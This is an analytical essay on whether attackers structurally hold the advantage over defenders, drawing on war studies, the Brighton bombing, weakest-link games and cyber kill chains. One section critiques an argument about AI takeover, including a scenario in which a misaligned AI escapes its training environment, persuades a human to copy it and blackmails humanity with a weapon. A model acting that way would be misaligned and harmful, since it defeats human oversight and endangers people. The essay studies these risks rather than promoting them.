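# Structural Arguments That Attackers Hold the Advantage over Defenders

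## What it means to say that attackers hold a structural advantage

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out and defending against a given kind of attack. The term comes from the study of war between states, where scholars use it to explain why some periods are more warlike than others. Writers on cyberattacks, biological weapons and artificial intelligence now use it too. People who say that attackers hold the advantage in one of these fields often mean only that attackers have been winning there. Those who call the advantage structural make the stronger claim that the way the conflict works makes the attacker's role easier than the defender's, regardless of either side's skill or wealth.

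Attackers hold a structural advantage if it would stay with the role of attacker even after the two sides swapped money and talent. Suppose a well-funded military hacking unit breaks into a school's computers. We learn little from this about attack and defense as such, since the same unit would probably have defended the school better than the school did. The unit's advantage is contingent, because the school would gain it if the two sides made that swap.

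### From conquest to cyberattacks

Most later writers start from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is the situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends partly on whether offense or defense has the advantage. He defined offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He then separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. Jervis thought the first question mattered most for arms races and the second for whether a crisis turns into a war.

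Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, kept the question of money and treated the question of timing as a separate concept, first-strike advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, accept this split. It is useful because a first-strike advantage goes to whichever side moves first, which could be either of two armed rivals. The two concepts do interact, as Van Evera (1998) shows in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. If a surprise strike reverses the ratio of forces between two states from 1:2 to 2:1, the reversal matters little when an attacker needs 3:1 to conquer, but it makes conquest possible when 1.5:1 is enough. A balance that favors offense therefore makes striking first more tempting, but this temptation is a consequence of the balance and does not measure it.

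Jervis also warns against judging the balance by recent results. Bismarck's wars were quick and decisive, with fairly small losses for the winner. European statesmen concluded that offense had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns then gave defense an overwhelming one.

The earliest writers applied the offense-defense balance only to the capture of territory. On land, the rule of thumb is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where he tries to break through. When the concept was extended to computer networks, the common belief became that offense has the advantage, although Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds that scholars lean toward this view without reaching consensus. Jervis returned to the subject with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog, collecting 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict,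 including "overall attacker advantage".

An attacker's "advantage" can mean that attack is easier than defense, or only that attack is easier than usual. Van Evera thinks that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual. By this definition, offense can be dominant even when attackers still need more resources than defenders. Structural arguments are usually meant to show that attack is easier than defense, and evidence that attack has become easier than it used to be does not establish that.

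### The contest success function

Economists who study conflict have a tool that makes the difference between structural and contingent advantages fairly exact. A contest success function is a formula giving the attacker's expected success from what each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe write it as

E[S] = F(A, D)

where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the expected value of S, some measure of how well the attack goes. S can be a plain yes or no. It can also be a matter of degree, such as the area of land captured.

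An attacker who wins by outspending the defender has a large A. An attacker who wins because the form of conflict suits attack has a favorable F, and would keep that benefit if both sides invested the same amount. How clearly we can separate A from F depends on how we measure investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that one can measure it as resources, as capabilities, or as the utility each side gives up. A team of unusually gifted hackers appears to have a favorable F if we count dollars, because each of its dollars buys more, but the same talent becomes part of A if we count capabilities. A fair test of a structural argument should therefore hold both skill and money equal.

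Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from the function. The first, which they call ratio-for-success, starts from a level of success that the attacker wants. One takes the defender's investment as given, finds the smallest attacking investment that would reach that level, and divides the first by the second. Say that a defender spends $10 million. If $5 million is the least that would give an attacker an even chance, the ratio is 2. If the attacker needs $30 million, the ratio is one third. A larger number means an easier attack. (Many other writers put the attacker's cost first, so that 3:1 describes a strong defense.)

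Their other measure, success-from-a-ratio, instead fixes the ratio of investments, for instance at equal spending, and measures how well the attacker can expect to do. Van Evera had already described versions of both measures in words for the case of conquest: the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success, and the probability that a determined aggressor could subdue a target with comparable resources. The equal-spending version comes closest to what a structural argument is about, because it removes differences in wealth from the comparison.

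Garfinkel and Dafoe use a function rather than a single number because the ratio of attacking to defending investment needed for success can change as spending grows, as it does in their own models. Under Sean Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition, the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to succeed against a state that has invested $1 million in defense. That definition assumes that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which may not be true. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids this problem because it compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender has actually deployed. Both definitions still treat success as all-or-nothing and as certain once the attacker has spent enough, so they are poorly suited to a campaign to disrupt another country's infrastructure, which can partly succeed.

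To explain where F comes from, Garfinkel and Dafoe break a conflict into pieces. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can strike a defender, and each point or route on it is an attack vector. For an army, the vectors might be stretches of a front. For a software company, they might be flaws in its code. Each vector has its own contest, and a rule combines the local results into the overall outcome. Several structural arguments depend on this rule. A defender can have the advantage at every point and still do badly overall if the attacker can concentrate on thinly defended points.

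### One balance or many

We can't say who holds the advantage until we specify what S measures, and the choice can reverse the answer. Jervis recounts a dispute between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that no naval superiority or victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans replied, in effect, that Britain could hold their colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel. Both points were sound. If S is the damage done to German trade, the balance favored the British attacker. If S is control of Germany, the same fleet could achieve almost nothing against the same opponent. Britain's naval strength owed a good deal to money, so its advantage was not purely structural. But the difference between the two results was structural, because more ships would have increased the damage to trade without bringing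 Britain closer to controlling Germany.

The balance depends as much on who is attacking whom as on the objective. An essay on the blog The Course Correct, republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example with three invented countries, with the attacker's cost first in each ratio. To take half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland would have to spend three times what Nationplace spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wants the whole country, the ratio falls to 1:1, because Nationplace's small population has to spread out to defend it. Against Stateground, which is badly exposed, Countryland's ratio is 1:2. If Nationplace attacks Countryland instead, the ratio is 1:6, because Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its forces for attack.

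The essay then multiplies the two ratios between Countryland and Nationplace, 3:1 and 1:6, to get what it calls a compound balance of 1:2, and concludes that both countries have reason to prefer attack. The product does not quite support that, because a product below one shows only that attack is cheaper than defense for at least one of the two countries. The 3 is a multiple of what Nationplace spends on defense and the 6 is a multiple of what it spends on attack, and the example doesn't give the ratio between those two sums. The example still supports the more modest conclusion that good defenses in one direction reveal little about the balance in the other.

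Jack Levy, a political scientist, argued in 1984 that writers had used the offense-defense balance to refer to so many different things that the concept was too vague to be useful. Some meant the ease of conquering territory, some the resources needed to overcome a defense, and some the incentive to strike first. Lohn finds a similar spread in the cyber literature, where the balance can refer to stability, spending, the extent of damage, a weak state's power to threaten a strong one, or the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is possible or even desirable. Even cost, which seems the most concrete of these, is hard to estimate. Lohn cites his own earlier work, in which estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude. The Course Correct essay lists the belief that there is an offense-defense balance as the first misconception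 about the subject.

The reply is to speak, as Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to, of "an" offense-defense balance, which exists relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Most of what historians have written about "the" balance then becomes a claim about European states trying to capture territory, which is narrower but still meaningful. Glaser and Kaufmann argue that critics have exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. The Course Correct's own example supports the reply more than it undermines it, because each of the ratios makes sense once we know who is attacking whom and for what. It is still unclear how to combine them. The essay uses a geometric mean, which turns balances of 3:1 and 1:50 into roughly 1:4, but leaves open whether averaging is the right method.

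So the concept survives, but structural arguments become harder to establish. Their proponents want them to hold whoever the two sides are, and one narrow balance that favors offense cannot show that. For instance, the argument that a single success suffices has to be checked for each new objective and form of conflict, because one success may not be enough there.

Suppose a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, faces humans with defensive AI, which acts as its operators intend and helps stop attacks. The objective could be sabotage, theft or takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. As the example of the British fleet suggests, an advantage in doing damage may not be an advantage in gaining control. The actors also need to be specified. Lohn thinks it likely that AI agents on both sides will be vulnerable to subversion,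 in which case the defenders' own tools are part of their attack surface. The roles may also change. The Course Correct counts a confrontation with an autonomous, misaligned system among the conflicts in which humans might have reason to attack first.

### Eighteen arguments from the cyber literature

Lohn went through the literature on cyber conflict and extracted nine arguments that offense has the advantage and nine that defense does. In the table below, only the entries in the first row are answers to each other.

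| Arguments for offense | Arguments for defense |
| --- | --- |
| One success is enough for the attacker | The attacker must get through all the defenses |
| Attackers choose the time | Attacks take time |
| Attackers choose the target | Defenders shape the digital terrain |
| Attackers choose their goals | Defenders can watch their own networks |
| Targets are easy to find | Defenders can install computing resources on the spot |
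| Defense has to be reliable | Defense can be resilient |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Defenders outnumber attackers |
| Defense has systematic vulnerabilities | Offense risks escalation |
| Defense has systemic vulnerabilities | Attackers lack legitimacy |

(In ordinary usage a systematic flaw recurs in the same form from case to case, while a systemic one belongs to a whole system and the connections within it.)

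Lohn asks how progress in AI would strengthen or weaken each argument. He does not defend the arguments, refute them or weigh them against one another, so having nine on each side is not evidence that the sides are evenly matched. The list also mixes structural arguments with contingent ones. Bureaucracy is a feature of the organizations that happen to do most of the defending, and a government's hacking unit may be very bureaucratic too. Legitimacy depends on the attacker, since Lohn says that states are the only attackers that can claim a legitimate use of offensive cyber operations. The argument that defenders outnumber attackers depends on current numbers, which could change.

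Other entries describe advantages that come with the role of attacker or defender. Defenders can configure and monitor their network, while attackers can choose the target and the time. The two arguments in the first row are also structural, and each can be true of a different defender even though they appear to contradict each other. Which one applies depends on whether an attacker can get in through any one of several entry points or must get past several barriers in sequence.

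## The claim that an attacker needs only one success

The best-known wording of the argument that an attacker needs only one success comes from the Provisional IRA, an armed group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and most of her cabinet were staying for their party's annual conference. The explosion killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. In a statement, the IRA admitted that it had been unlucky but told her, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." McIntyre (2024), in *The Iron Lady and the IRA*, takes this wording from a 2001 book by Taylor. The chronology of the conflict that CAIN publishes at Ulster University gives the same words with different punctuation.

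Computer security specialists call this asymmetry the defender's dilemma, and policy writers still rely on it. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, starts from the claim that attackers in cyberspace have long had "significant structural advantages" because defenders must secure vast attack surfaces while attackers need to succeed only once.

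Put this way, the claim sounds like simple arithmetic. It actually rests on at least five premises:

- There are many routes to the target.
- Success on any one route achieves the attacker's objective.
- The attacker can find a weak route.
- A failed attempt costs the attacker little.
- The defender cannot tell where to concentrate.

### Where the premises hold and where they fail

An attacker had many possible routes at the Brighton conference. Police searched bags at the conference center, but Riddell, Brown and Wood (1984) reported in the Financial Times article *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* that the Grand, the hotel next door, had no bag searches or metal detectors. Many conference pass holders said they had walked into the hotel unchecked. Patrick Magee, who planted the bomb, didn't need a pass because he had booked a room about a month earlier, when the Grand was an ordinary hotel.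 The police would therefore have had to guard it for weeks, not only for the four days of the conference.

Computer networks usually have far more routes than a hotel. Lohn adds that attackers can put off choosing a goal until they are inside, and then steal data, flip a circuit breaker or deface a website, whichever is easiest. The defender has to prevent all of these. But some attackers have very few routes. Lohn's example is a military unit that intends to break into a specific building and needs hackers to release the door locks, so the hackers can't switch to a different building.

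Whether a single route is enough depends on the attacker's objective. One was enough with Heartbleed, a software flaw that became public in 2014 and let attackers read other people's private information from web servers. The servers' owners had set them up so that users could fetch their own data directly, and Lohn explains that this left few other defenses in the way.

Whether one success would have been enough for the IRA at Brighton depends on which of its aims we consider. According to Davies (1984), in *The calculation of evil*, an IRA spokesman said the aim was to kill the entire cabinet, and one well-placed bomb might have done that. But the IRA's larger objective was British withdrawal from Northern Ireland. According to McIntyre, the group expected that after Thatcher's death the British would add up their losses, beginning with Airey Neave and Lord Mountbatten, and ask whether staying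 was worth it. Neave had been Thatcher's spokesman on Northern Ireland in opposition, and a smaller republican group, the INLA, killed him with a car bomb in March 1979. The IRA killed Mountbatten, a cousin of the Queen, that August.

So by the IRA's own reasoning, killing Thatcher would have been one more success in a series. McIntyre finds that the earlier killings hardened Thatcher's stance, so they had also worked against the IRA's objective. The IRA may have been right that it needed only one success to assassinate a prime minister, but its statement was much less convincing as an account of how to change a government's policy.

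Finding a weak route on the internet often takes little effort. Attackers can scan for exposed machines with publicly available tools, or release a worm that tries the same flaw on every computer it reaches. It was harder in Brighton, where Magee found the gap in the hotel's security but not the right room. He expected Thatcher to stay on an upper floor, and his bomb went off five floors above her suite. McIntyre thinks the bomb would probably have killed her if she had been in her bathroom when it exploded. An attacker can therefore find a way in and still lack the information needed to succeed.

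Lohn thinks a failed cyberattack usually does the attacker little harm unless it exposes methods or infrastructure needed for the next attempt. The Real IRA, a later breakaway group, seems to have reasoned the same way about bombs. According to The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated `Real IRA' needs to `get lucky' only once*, the group appeared intent on continuing its attacks so that one would eventually succeed, even as devices such as a mortar bomb at a barracks in Derry failed to explode. But when a group is full of informers, as the headline describes this one, each attempt also gives the police another chance to catch its members.

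The Brighton bombing shows how much a near miss can harm the attackers. McIntyre describes a rise in support for Thatcher and her party after the bombing. Politicians on the left of the Labour Party, who had been talking to Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, felt obliged to stop. The police identified Magee from a palm print on his hotel registration card, and he went to prison.

The same case supports the premise that defenders cannot tell where to concentrate. Roger Birch, the chief constable responsible for the conference, conceded that the bombers had found a gap in his precautions. He indicated that planning had focused on striking miners, whom the police expected to demonstrate there. When the party returned to Brighton four years later, in 1988, the uncertainty had largely gone, because the police knew whom the IRA wanted to kill and where she would be that week. The Los Angeles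 Times' *Thatcher, IRA Trade Barbs as Tories Meet in Brighton* put the police presence at more than 1,500 officers. The IRA said that it took "great delight" in the expense, which suggests that it counted the cost of a good defense as another kind of success.

### The arithmetic of many routes

Suppose that there are n routes, and that an attacker who tries all of them has the same probability q of breaching each. If the results are independent, the attacker fails everywhere with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

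P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With 100 routes and a 1 percent chance of a breach on each, P is 63 percent. With ten routes, P is about 10 percent, and with a thousand, a breach is almost certain. To bring P down to 10 percent, a defender with 100 routes must cut q to about 0.1 percent, making each route a tenth as likely to be breached.

The formula also applies to repeated attempts, as long as these too are independent. Lohn points out that if AI lets attackers try more often in the same period, defenders must stop a larger share of attempts to keep the rate of intrusions the same. When q is small, it must fall by about half to offset twice as many attempts.

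P depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. If all 100 routes run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker knows a flaw in it, then the attacker can breach either all of them or none, and P is 1 percent instead of 63. If ten different programs each protect ten routes, P is about 10 percent. Uncertainty about the attacker's skill has a similar effect. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the attacker is skilled enough to breach each route with probability 10 percent, and that otherwise the attacker can't breach any. The average chance per route is still 1 percent, but P is only 10 percent, and adding thousands more routes would hardly raise it.

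Correlation between routes thus helps the defender if the average q stays the same and one breach is enough for the attacker. It helps the defender less if the damage grows with the number of breaches, because breaches will tend to happen together. If the attacker had to pass the same points in sequence, as layers, correlation would help the attacker.

A limit on the number of attempts matters just as much. In the original example, an attacker limited to ten attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding, however many routes there are, and an attacker limited to one has a 1 percent chance. If each failure brings a 10 percent risk of being caught and stopped for good, the chance of ever succeeding is about 9 percent.

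Many attackers face such limits. The Conservative conference brought the cabinet together under one roof only once a year. Withers estimates that a sophisticated cyberattack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, and thinks this helps explain why such attacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He argues that an AI able to run an attack from start to finish would remove much of this constraint. A deadline can also limit attempts. Lohn notes that a few defensive successes may be enough if they delay the attacker until a crisis has passed, or until the defender has finalized the data the attacker wanted to corrupt.

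All of this assumes that the attacker picks routes blindly. Suppose instead that an attack has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding on each of 99 routes and a 50 percent chance on one other. A single attempt on a random route still has about a 1 percent chance, but an attacker who knows which route is weak has a 50 percent chance on the first try. Being able to find the weak route can therefore make up for being unable to fail without much harm, and vice versa. Attackers with many routes are in serious trouble only if they lack both abilities.

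The attacker's chances also depend on how its knowledge compares with the defender's. Lohn imagines a defensive AI that finds and fixes a million techniques and vulnerabilities, while an offensive AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. Suppose the million make up 99.9 percent of all that exist, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of the total. The attacker then has about a 63 percent chance of having found at least one that the defender missed.

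This conclusion depends on the sample being random. As Lohn also says, the better system might find everything the worse one finds and more, in which case the attacker's chance is zero and only an equally capable attacker poses a threat. I expect most real cases to fall in between, since easy flaws are easy for both sides to find. The formula doesn't measure how much the two sides' discoveries overlap, and that overlap can change the attacker's chance from 63 percent to zero.

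### Weakest-link games

So far q has been a fixed number, but attackers and defenders both decide how much to spend and where. Economists study this with weakest-link games, in which the least protected point determines how well the whole is protected.

Hirshleifer (1983) introduced the idea in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* with an imaginary round island, where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so no resident gains by building higher than the lowest neighbor. In the model, residents end up with dikes of equal height, but that height may as easily be poor as good. They are less tempted to leave the work to others than they would be if contributions simply added up, because nobody else's dike can make up for a missing one.

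Hirshleifer's game models several defenders who depend on one another, such as companies that share a network, but it has no attacker. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) adds one. The defender has to hold every front, the attacker has to win on only one, and both choose how much effort to make. Clark and Konrad find that multiple fronts put the defender at a considerable disadvantage, even when each front taken alone favors defense. With some probability, the defender gives up without making any effort.

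A small example shows why giving up can be rational. Suppose overall victory is worth $1 million to each side, neither sees the other's spending in advance, and the defender's chance of holding a front equals the defender's share of the total spent there. With one front, each side does best by spending $250,000. The defender wins half the time and comes out $250,000 ahead on average.

With two fronts, each side spends $125,000 per front. The defender holds both fronts only a quarter of the time, which is worth $250,000, the same amount the defense cost. With three fronts, by the same reasoning, the defender would spend $187,500 for a one-in-eight chance worth $125,000, so it would do better to spend nothing.

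But if the defender always gave up, the attacker could win by spending almost nothing, and defending against such a cheap attack would be worthwhile. The game therefore reaches equilibrium only if the defender chooses at random whether to defend. With n fronts, where n is at least two, the defender protects all of them with probability 1/(n − 1) and otherwise protects none. With ten fronts, the defender protects them one time in nine. When it does, it spends about $350,000 against the attacker's $39,000 and holds any given front 90 percent of the time, but it holds all ten only 35 percent of the time. Overall, the attacker wins about 96 percent of the time.

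This is probably the best mathematical support for the one-success argument, because the two sides have equal stakes and pay the same prices, so the attacker's advantage comes entirely from the role. But the result depends heavily on the assumption of equal stakes. If the defender valued victory 99 times as much as the attacker did, the defender would always fight for ten fronts and hold them all about 90 percent of the time. That advantage would depend on the unequal stakes, but real defenders often do have more to lose than a thief has to gain.

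In a pure weakest-link game, a defender should never give up only some of the targets, since losing one means losing everything. Giving up some can be the best reply when each target has its own value. A company that would have to spend $150,000 to protect a server worth $100,000 should leave that server unprotected and protect the ones worth more.

The defender may also be able to close a front, so that the attacker can no longer win there. In the ten-front example the defender's average gain is zero, and with a single front it is $250,000, so closing the other nine would be worth up to that amount. The Brighton police did a little of this. According to Riddell and colleagues, the hotel bar, normally public, was open only to people connected with the conference, and officers kept passers-by off the forecourt of the conference center.

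### The single domain theorem

The one-success argument can apply to whole fields of conflict as well as to points on an attack surface. In the LessWrong post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) apply it to AI takeover, asking whether defensive AI could stop a misaligned or hostile AI powerful enough to attempt one. They start from the one-success argument, which they call the "many-to-one" problem, and claim that offense has often won historically because of it. That claim is hard to reconcile with land warfare, where the usual rule of thumb favors the defender.

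The post then proposes a "single domain theorem", under which the entire defense fails if offense can beat defense in just one domain sufficient for takeover, however strong the defense is elsewhere. The possible domains include long-term planning, manipulating humans, hacking, and creating new science and technology.

The theorem is true by definition. A domain is sufficient for takeover if whoever wins there can take over, so an AI that wins in such a domain can take over. For the same reason, the theorem can't establish whether any domain is in fact sufficient, which is what people who disagree about takeover are arguing about. The authors accept that it is unclear how strong an AI's abilities in one domain would have to be, but they suggest that making an incredibly deadly bioweapon plausibly meets the bar.

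I don't think their main illustration shows that a single domain is enough. In it, an AI escapes its training environment, persuades a human to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys. This short attack chain requires hacking, persuasion and control of a weapon, and humans could interrupt it at several points.

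The bioweapon is a better candidate, but it raises the problem of the British fleet again, because the power to do damage may not bring control. An AI that killed most people would still need electricity, working computers and someone or something to maintain them. In the slower scenario from the same source, the AI gains control of factories or robots before it strikes. Blackmail might get around this, since a threat can work while the people who run the power stations are still alive. Whether it did would depend on how governments responded, and the AI's skill in biology would not settle that. If the objective were only to kill a very large number of people, biology alone might well be enough.

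The post also estimates the present balance in each domain, rating biology "strongly offense dominant" and cyber "moderately" so. Even if these ratings are right, they don't meet the theorem's condition, which is a victory. Attack can be easier than defense in a domain for decades without anyone gaining control of the world by winning there.

The authors describe the ratings as speculative. When a reader suspected that a language model had written much of the post, otto.barten replied that AI had helped write parts of it and contributed some of the ideas, that roughly half involved no AI assistance, and that the authors vouched for the contents. The AI assistance doesn't affect the theorem, which readers can check themselves, but it is another reason to look for independent support before relying on the ratings.

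The claim also depends on where one domain ends and the next begins. If a domain is as broad as "gaining power over humans", winning in it is enough for a takeover, but it already includes most of the steps that defenders would try to block. Narrower domains make the claim more informative but less likely to be true. "Winning at hacking" could mean breaking into one company's servers or controlling nearly every networked computer in the world, and only the second would come close to a takeover.

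## Defense in depth, where the attacker must pass every layer

Some professional intrusion investigators think the one-success argument is backwards, because the attacker must get every step right and the defender needs to catch only one. They have in mind defense in depth, where an attack must pass every one of several defensive layers. In an example from Lohn, an attacker may have to contact a machine without triggering its firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus, and move data without triggering a program that looks for unusual behavior. A mistake at any of these points could foil the attack.

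### The slogan reversed

*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) pairs the defender's dilemma with its reverse, the intruder's dilemma, in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. Bejtlich didn't reject the defender's dilemma, and wrote that in most places a foothold on one machine soon leads to control of the others. But an intruder who spreads to more machines also leaves more traces, so someone is more likely to notice.

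Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) concluded in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* that, contrary to conventional wisdom, people who break into computer networks have "no inherent advantage over defenders". They worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. The military calls this a chain because a deficiency at any one step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and his coauthors reasoned that defenders can likewise stop a network intrusion by blocking any one of its steps.

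The name "attacker's dilemma" comes from Bianco's (2021) talk *Five Lies and a Truth*. He thinks the older slogan misleads because it covers only the initial point of entry. Getting in gives the attacker a foothold, and most of the work comes afterwards. Magonia's blog post *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, which grew out of a conversation with Bianco, adds that defenders can detect something in all but one stage of the kill chain. Because the two are former colleagues, the post expands Bianco's case more than it independently supports it.

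Bejtlich says only that one detection lets the defender begin to respond, while Hutchins and his coauthors say that one mitigation stops the attack. In the kill chain paper, they record for each stage whether the defender had no relevant capability, a passive detection or a mitigation. An alarm that nobody reads for days may count as a detection, but it doesn't stop the attack. Bejtlich also says his claim depends on how much the defenders can see, which the security team often can't control because other people own the computers.

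### One intrusion in seven stages

Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into seven stages. They illustrate these with malicious emails that Lockheed Martin's incident response team caught in March 2009. The first went to five people on March 3, claimed to come from someone at a professional society for aerospace engineers, and carried what looked like a nomination form.

1. Reconnaissance is the choice and study of targets. The form was an exact copy of one on the society's website, so the attackers had evidently looked there.
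2. Weaponization means hiding malicious code in something that the target will open. The attackers used a PDF file.
3. Delivery brings the file to the target, in this case by email.
4. Exploitation sets the code running, usually through a software flaw. Adobe had documented the flaw in its PDF software on February 19 but did not release a patch until March 10.
5. Installation gives the intruder lasting access to the machine. The PDF contained a backdoor program for this purpose.
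6. Command and control connects the machine to a server from which the intruders can direct it.
7. Actions on objectives are the theft or sabotage that the intruders came for. They never got this far.

After the team spotted the attachment, its analysts worked out what the file would have done in the later stages of the attack. No patch existed that week, which ruled out the obvious defense against exploitation, so a different layer had to stop the attack.

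An email on March 23 was a harder test of the idea because it used a zero-day, a software flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. But the attackers had reused the backdoor and some of the infrastructure from their earlier attempts, and the defenders recognized these and blocked the email on delivery. The zero-day would have helped the attackers only at the fourth stage. Magonia makes a similar point about Stuxnet, a famously advanced piece of malware that used just four zero-days. An attacker with a new zero-day for every step would be very unusual.

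This is good evidence that layers can work as Hutchins and his coauthors describe. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because a company can write such an account only about intrusions it noticed.

### Steps and attempts

Suppose that an attack has k steps and that the attacker passes each of them with probability s. If the steps are independent, a single attempt succeeds with probability s^k. An attacker who makes m independent attempts then succeeds at least once with probability

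P = 1 − (1 − s^k)^m

An attacker with an 80 percent chance of passing each of seven steps has a 21 percent chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

Both slogans describe this system, but each leaves out a quantity. The slogan that the attacker needs only one success leaves out k, the number of steps. If k is 1, the formula becomes the one for many routes, with s in place of q. The slogan that the attacker must get every step right leaves out m, the number of attempts. If m is 1, the attacker's chance is s^k, which shrinks quickly as steps are added.

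Both slogans can also be true of a single attempt. Suppose each layer has ten gaps and the attacker has a 15 percent chance of getting through any one of them. The attacker then has about an 80 percent chance of passing that layer. One gap is enough to get through a layer, but the attacker still has to pass every layer.

The formula shows why defenders favor layers. To hold an attacker with ten attempts to a 10 percent chance of success, a defender with one layer must stop about 99 percent of attempts. With seven layers, each needs to stop only 48 percent of the attempts that reach it. If each layer lets 80 percent through, an attacker with ten attempts has a 90 percent chance of getting past seven layers and a 36 percent chance of getting past fourteen.

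But k is easy to exaggerate. Describing the attack in more detail can turn seven stages into thirty, but this makes the attack no harder, because each smaller step is easier to pass. k should count only the steps at which the defender has a real chance of stopping the attacker. Weaponization, for instance, happens on the attacker's own computers, and much reconnaissance happens on public websites. If the defender can do nothing at those two stages, five steps remain. A single attempt then succeeds 33 percent of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 98 percent of the time.

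The formula also assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning, which may understate the attacker's chances. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on the progress of a different model before it. RAND warns that the same could happen where defenders have only partly patched a system or not fully resolved an incident. If an attack has seven steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, three fresh attempts give the attacker a 51 percent chance of completing it. If each new attempt can resume at the step where the last one failed, the chance is 74 percent.

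But the risk of being caught limits the number of attempts here, as it did with many routes. Lohn notes that discovering an attack can help defenders trace it and disrupt the infrastructure behind it. If every failed attempt had an even chance of ending the campaign, an attacker with a 21 percent chance of success per attempt would eventually succeed in only 35 percent of campaigns, even with no other limit on attempts.

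The three blocked emails in the Lockheed Martin case fit either view. An attacker with an 80 percent chance of passing each of seven steps would still fail three times in a row about half the time.

Layers can also protect a network by slowing the attacker until someone notices. Lohn distinguishes barriers meant to do this from barriers meant to be too numerous for an attacker to pass in one campaign. Locking an account after several wrong passwords slows an attacker in this way, as does requiring a human to approve large file transfers. This protection weakens if AI speeds up the attacker's progress through the layers more than it speeds up detection.

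### Layers that fail together

We have assumed so far that the steps are independent, but defenders have good reason to doubt that they are. The usual way to picture the problem is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. Each layer of defense is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it, but an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

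Reason traced some holes to mistakes by people on the spot and others to what he called latent conditions, such as bad design or understaffing. Latent conditions are especially troublesome here because one can open holes in several slices at once. The model also needs adjusting for attackers, because they look for places where the holes already line up, whereas in an accident the holes line up by chance.

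A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that defeats several layers at once. In a company's network, for example, one administrator account may control the email filter, the antivirus and the logs, so an attacker who takes over that account can disable all three.

Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. If instead a shared cause defeats all three 5 percent of the time, and each layer still fails 10 percent of the time overall, they fail together about 5 percent of the time, which is fifty times as often. A defender who tested the layers one by one would see no difference between the two cases, since each layer would fail 10 percent of the time in both.

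Adding layers hardly helps against a shared cause of failure. With the same 5 percent chance of a shared cause, two layers fail together 5.3 percent of the time and three layers 5.0 percent, and even a hundred layers would not bring the rate below 5 percent. The defender would gain far more by making the shared cause half as likely. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's chances further if the shared cause can occur independently on each attempt. An attacker who tried ten times would then have about a 40 percent chance of getting through all three layers at least once, compared with 1 percent if the layers failed independently.

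The attacker's skill can link the steps in much the same way. Suppose that half of all attackers pass each step 99 percent of the time, and the other half 61 percent. The average is still 80 percent, but an attacker picked at random gets through all seven steps on the first attempt 48 percent of the time, instead of 21. Over ten attempts, the chance of getting through at least once is 64 percent instead of 90, because the weaker attackers mostly keep failing. A defender who knows only the average therefore underestimates the danger of a single attempt and overestimates how much repeated attempts help the attacker.

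In some cases the attacker faces hardly any further layers, as Lohn says of Heartbleed. The attacker still had to get every step right, but this did little to protect the servers because there was little more than one step. Magonia concedes that in some edge cases malicious code steals passwords as soon as it runs, though such thefts are typically an early stage of a longer attack.

The number of steps an attacker needs depends on how the defender has built the network and on what the attacker wants. Stealing passwords from an exposed server may take one step, while shutting down a whole company may take dozens.

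Adding layers helps defenders most when the layers fail for different reasons. *Cyber Kill Chain vs. Defense Effectiveness* (Frei and Artes, 2013) concluded from extensive live tests of security products that preventing every attack is an illusion. It advised organizations to assume that intruders are already inside and to add breach detection to prevention. This helps most if the detector and the filter in front of it rely on different information. If both check files against the same list of known malicious files, a new malicious file will get past both.

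### AI models on a 32-step attack

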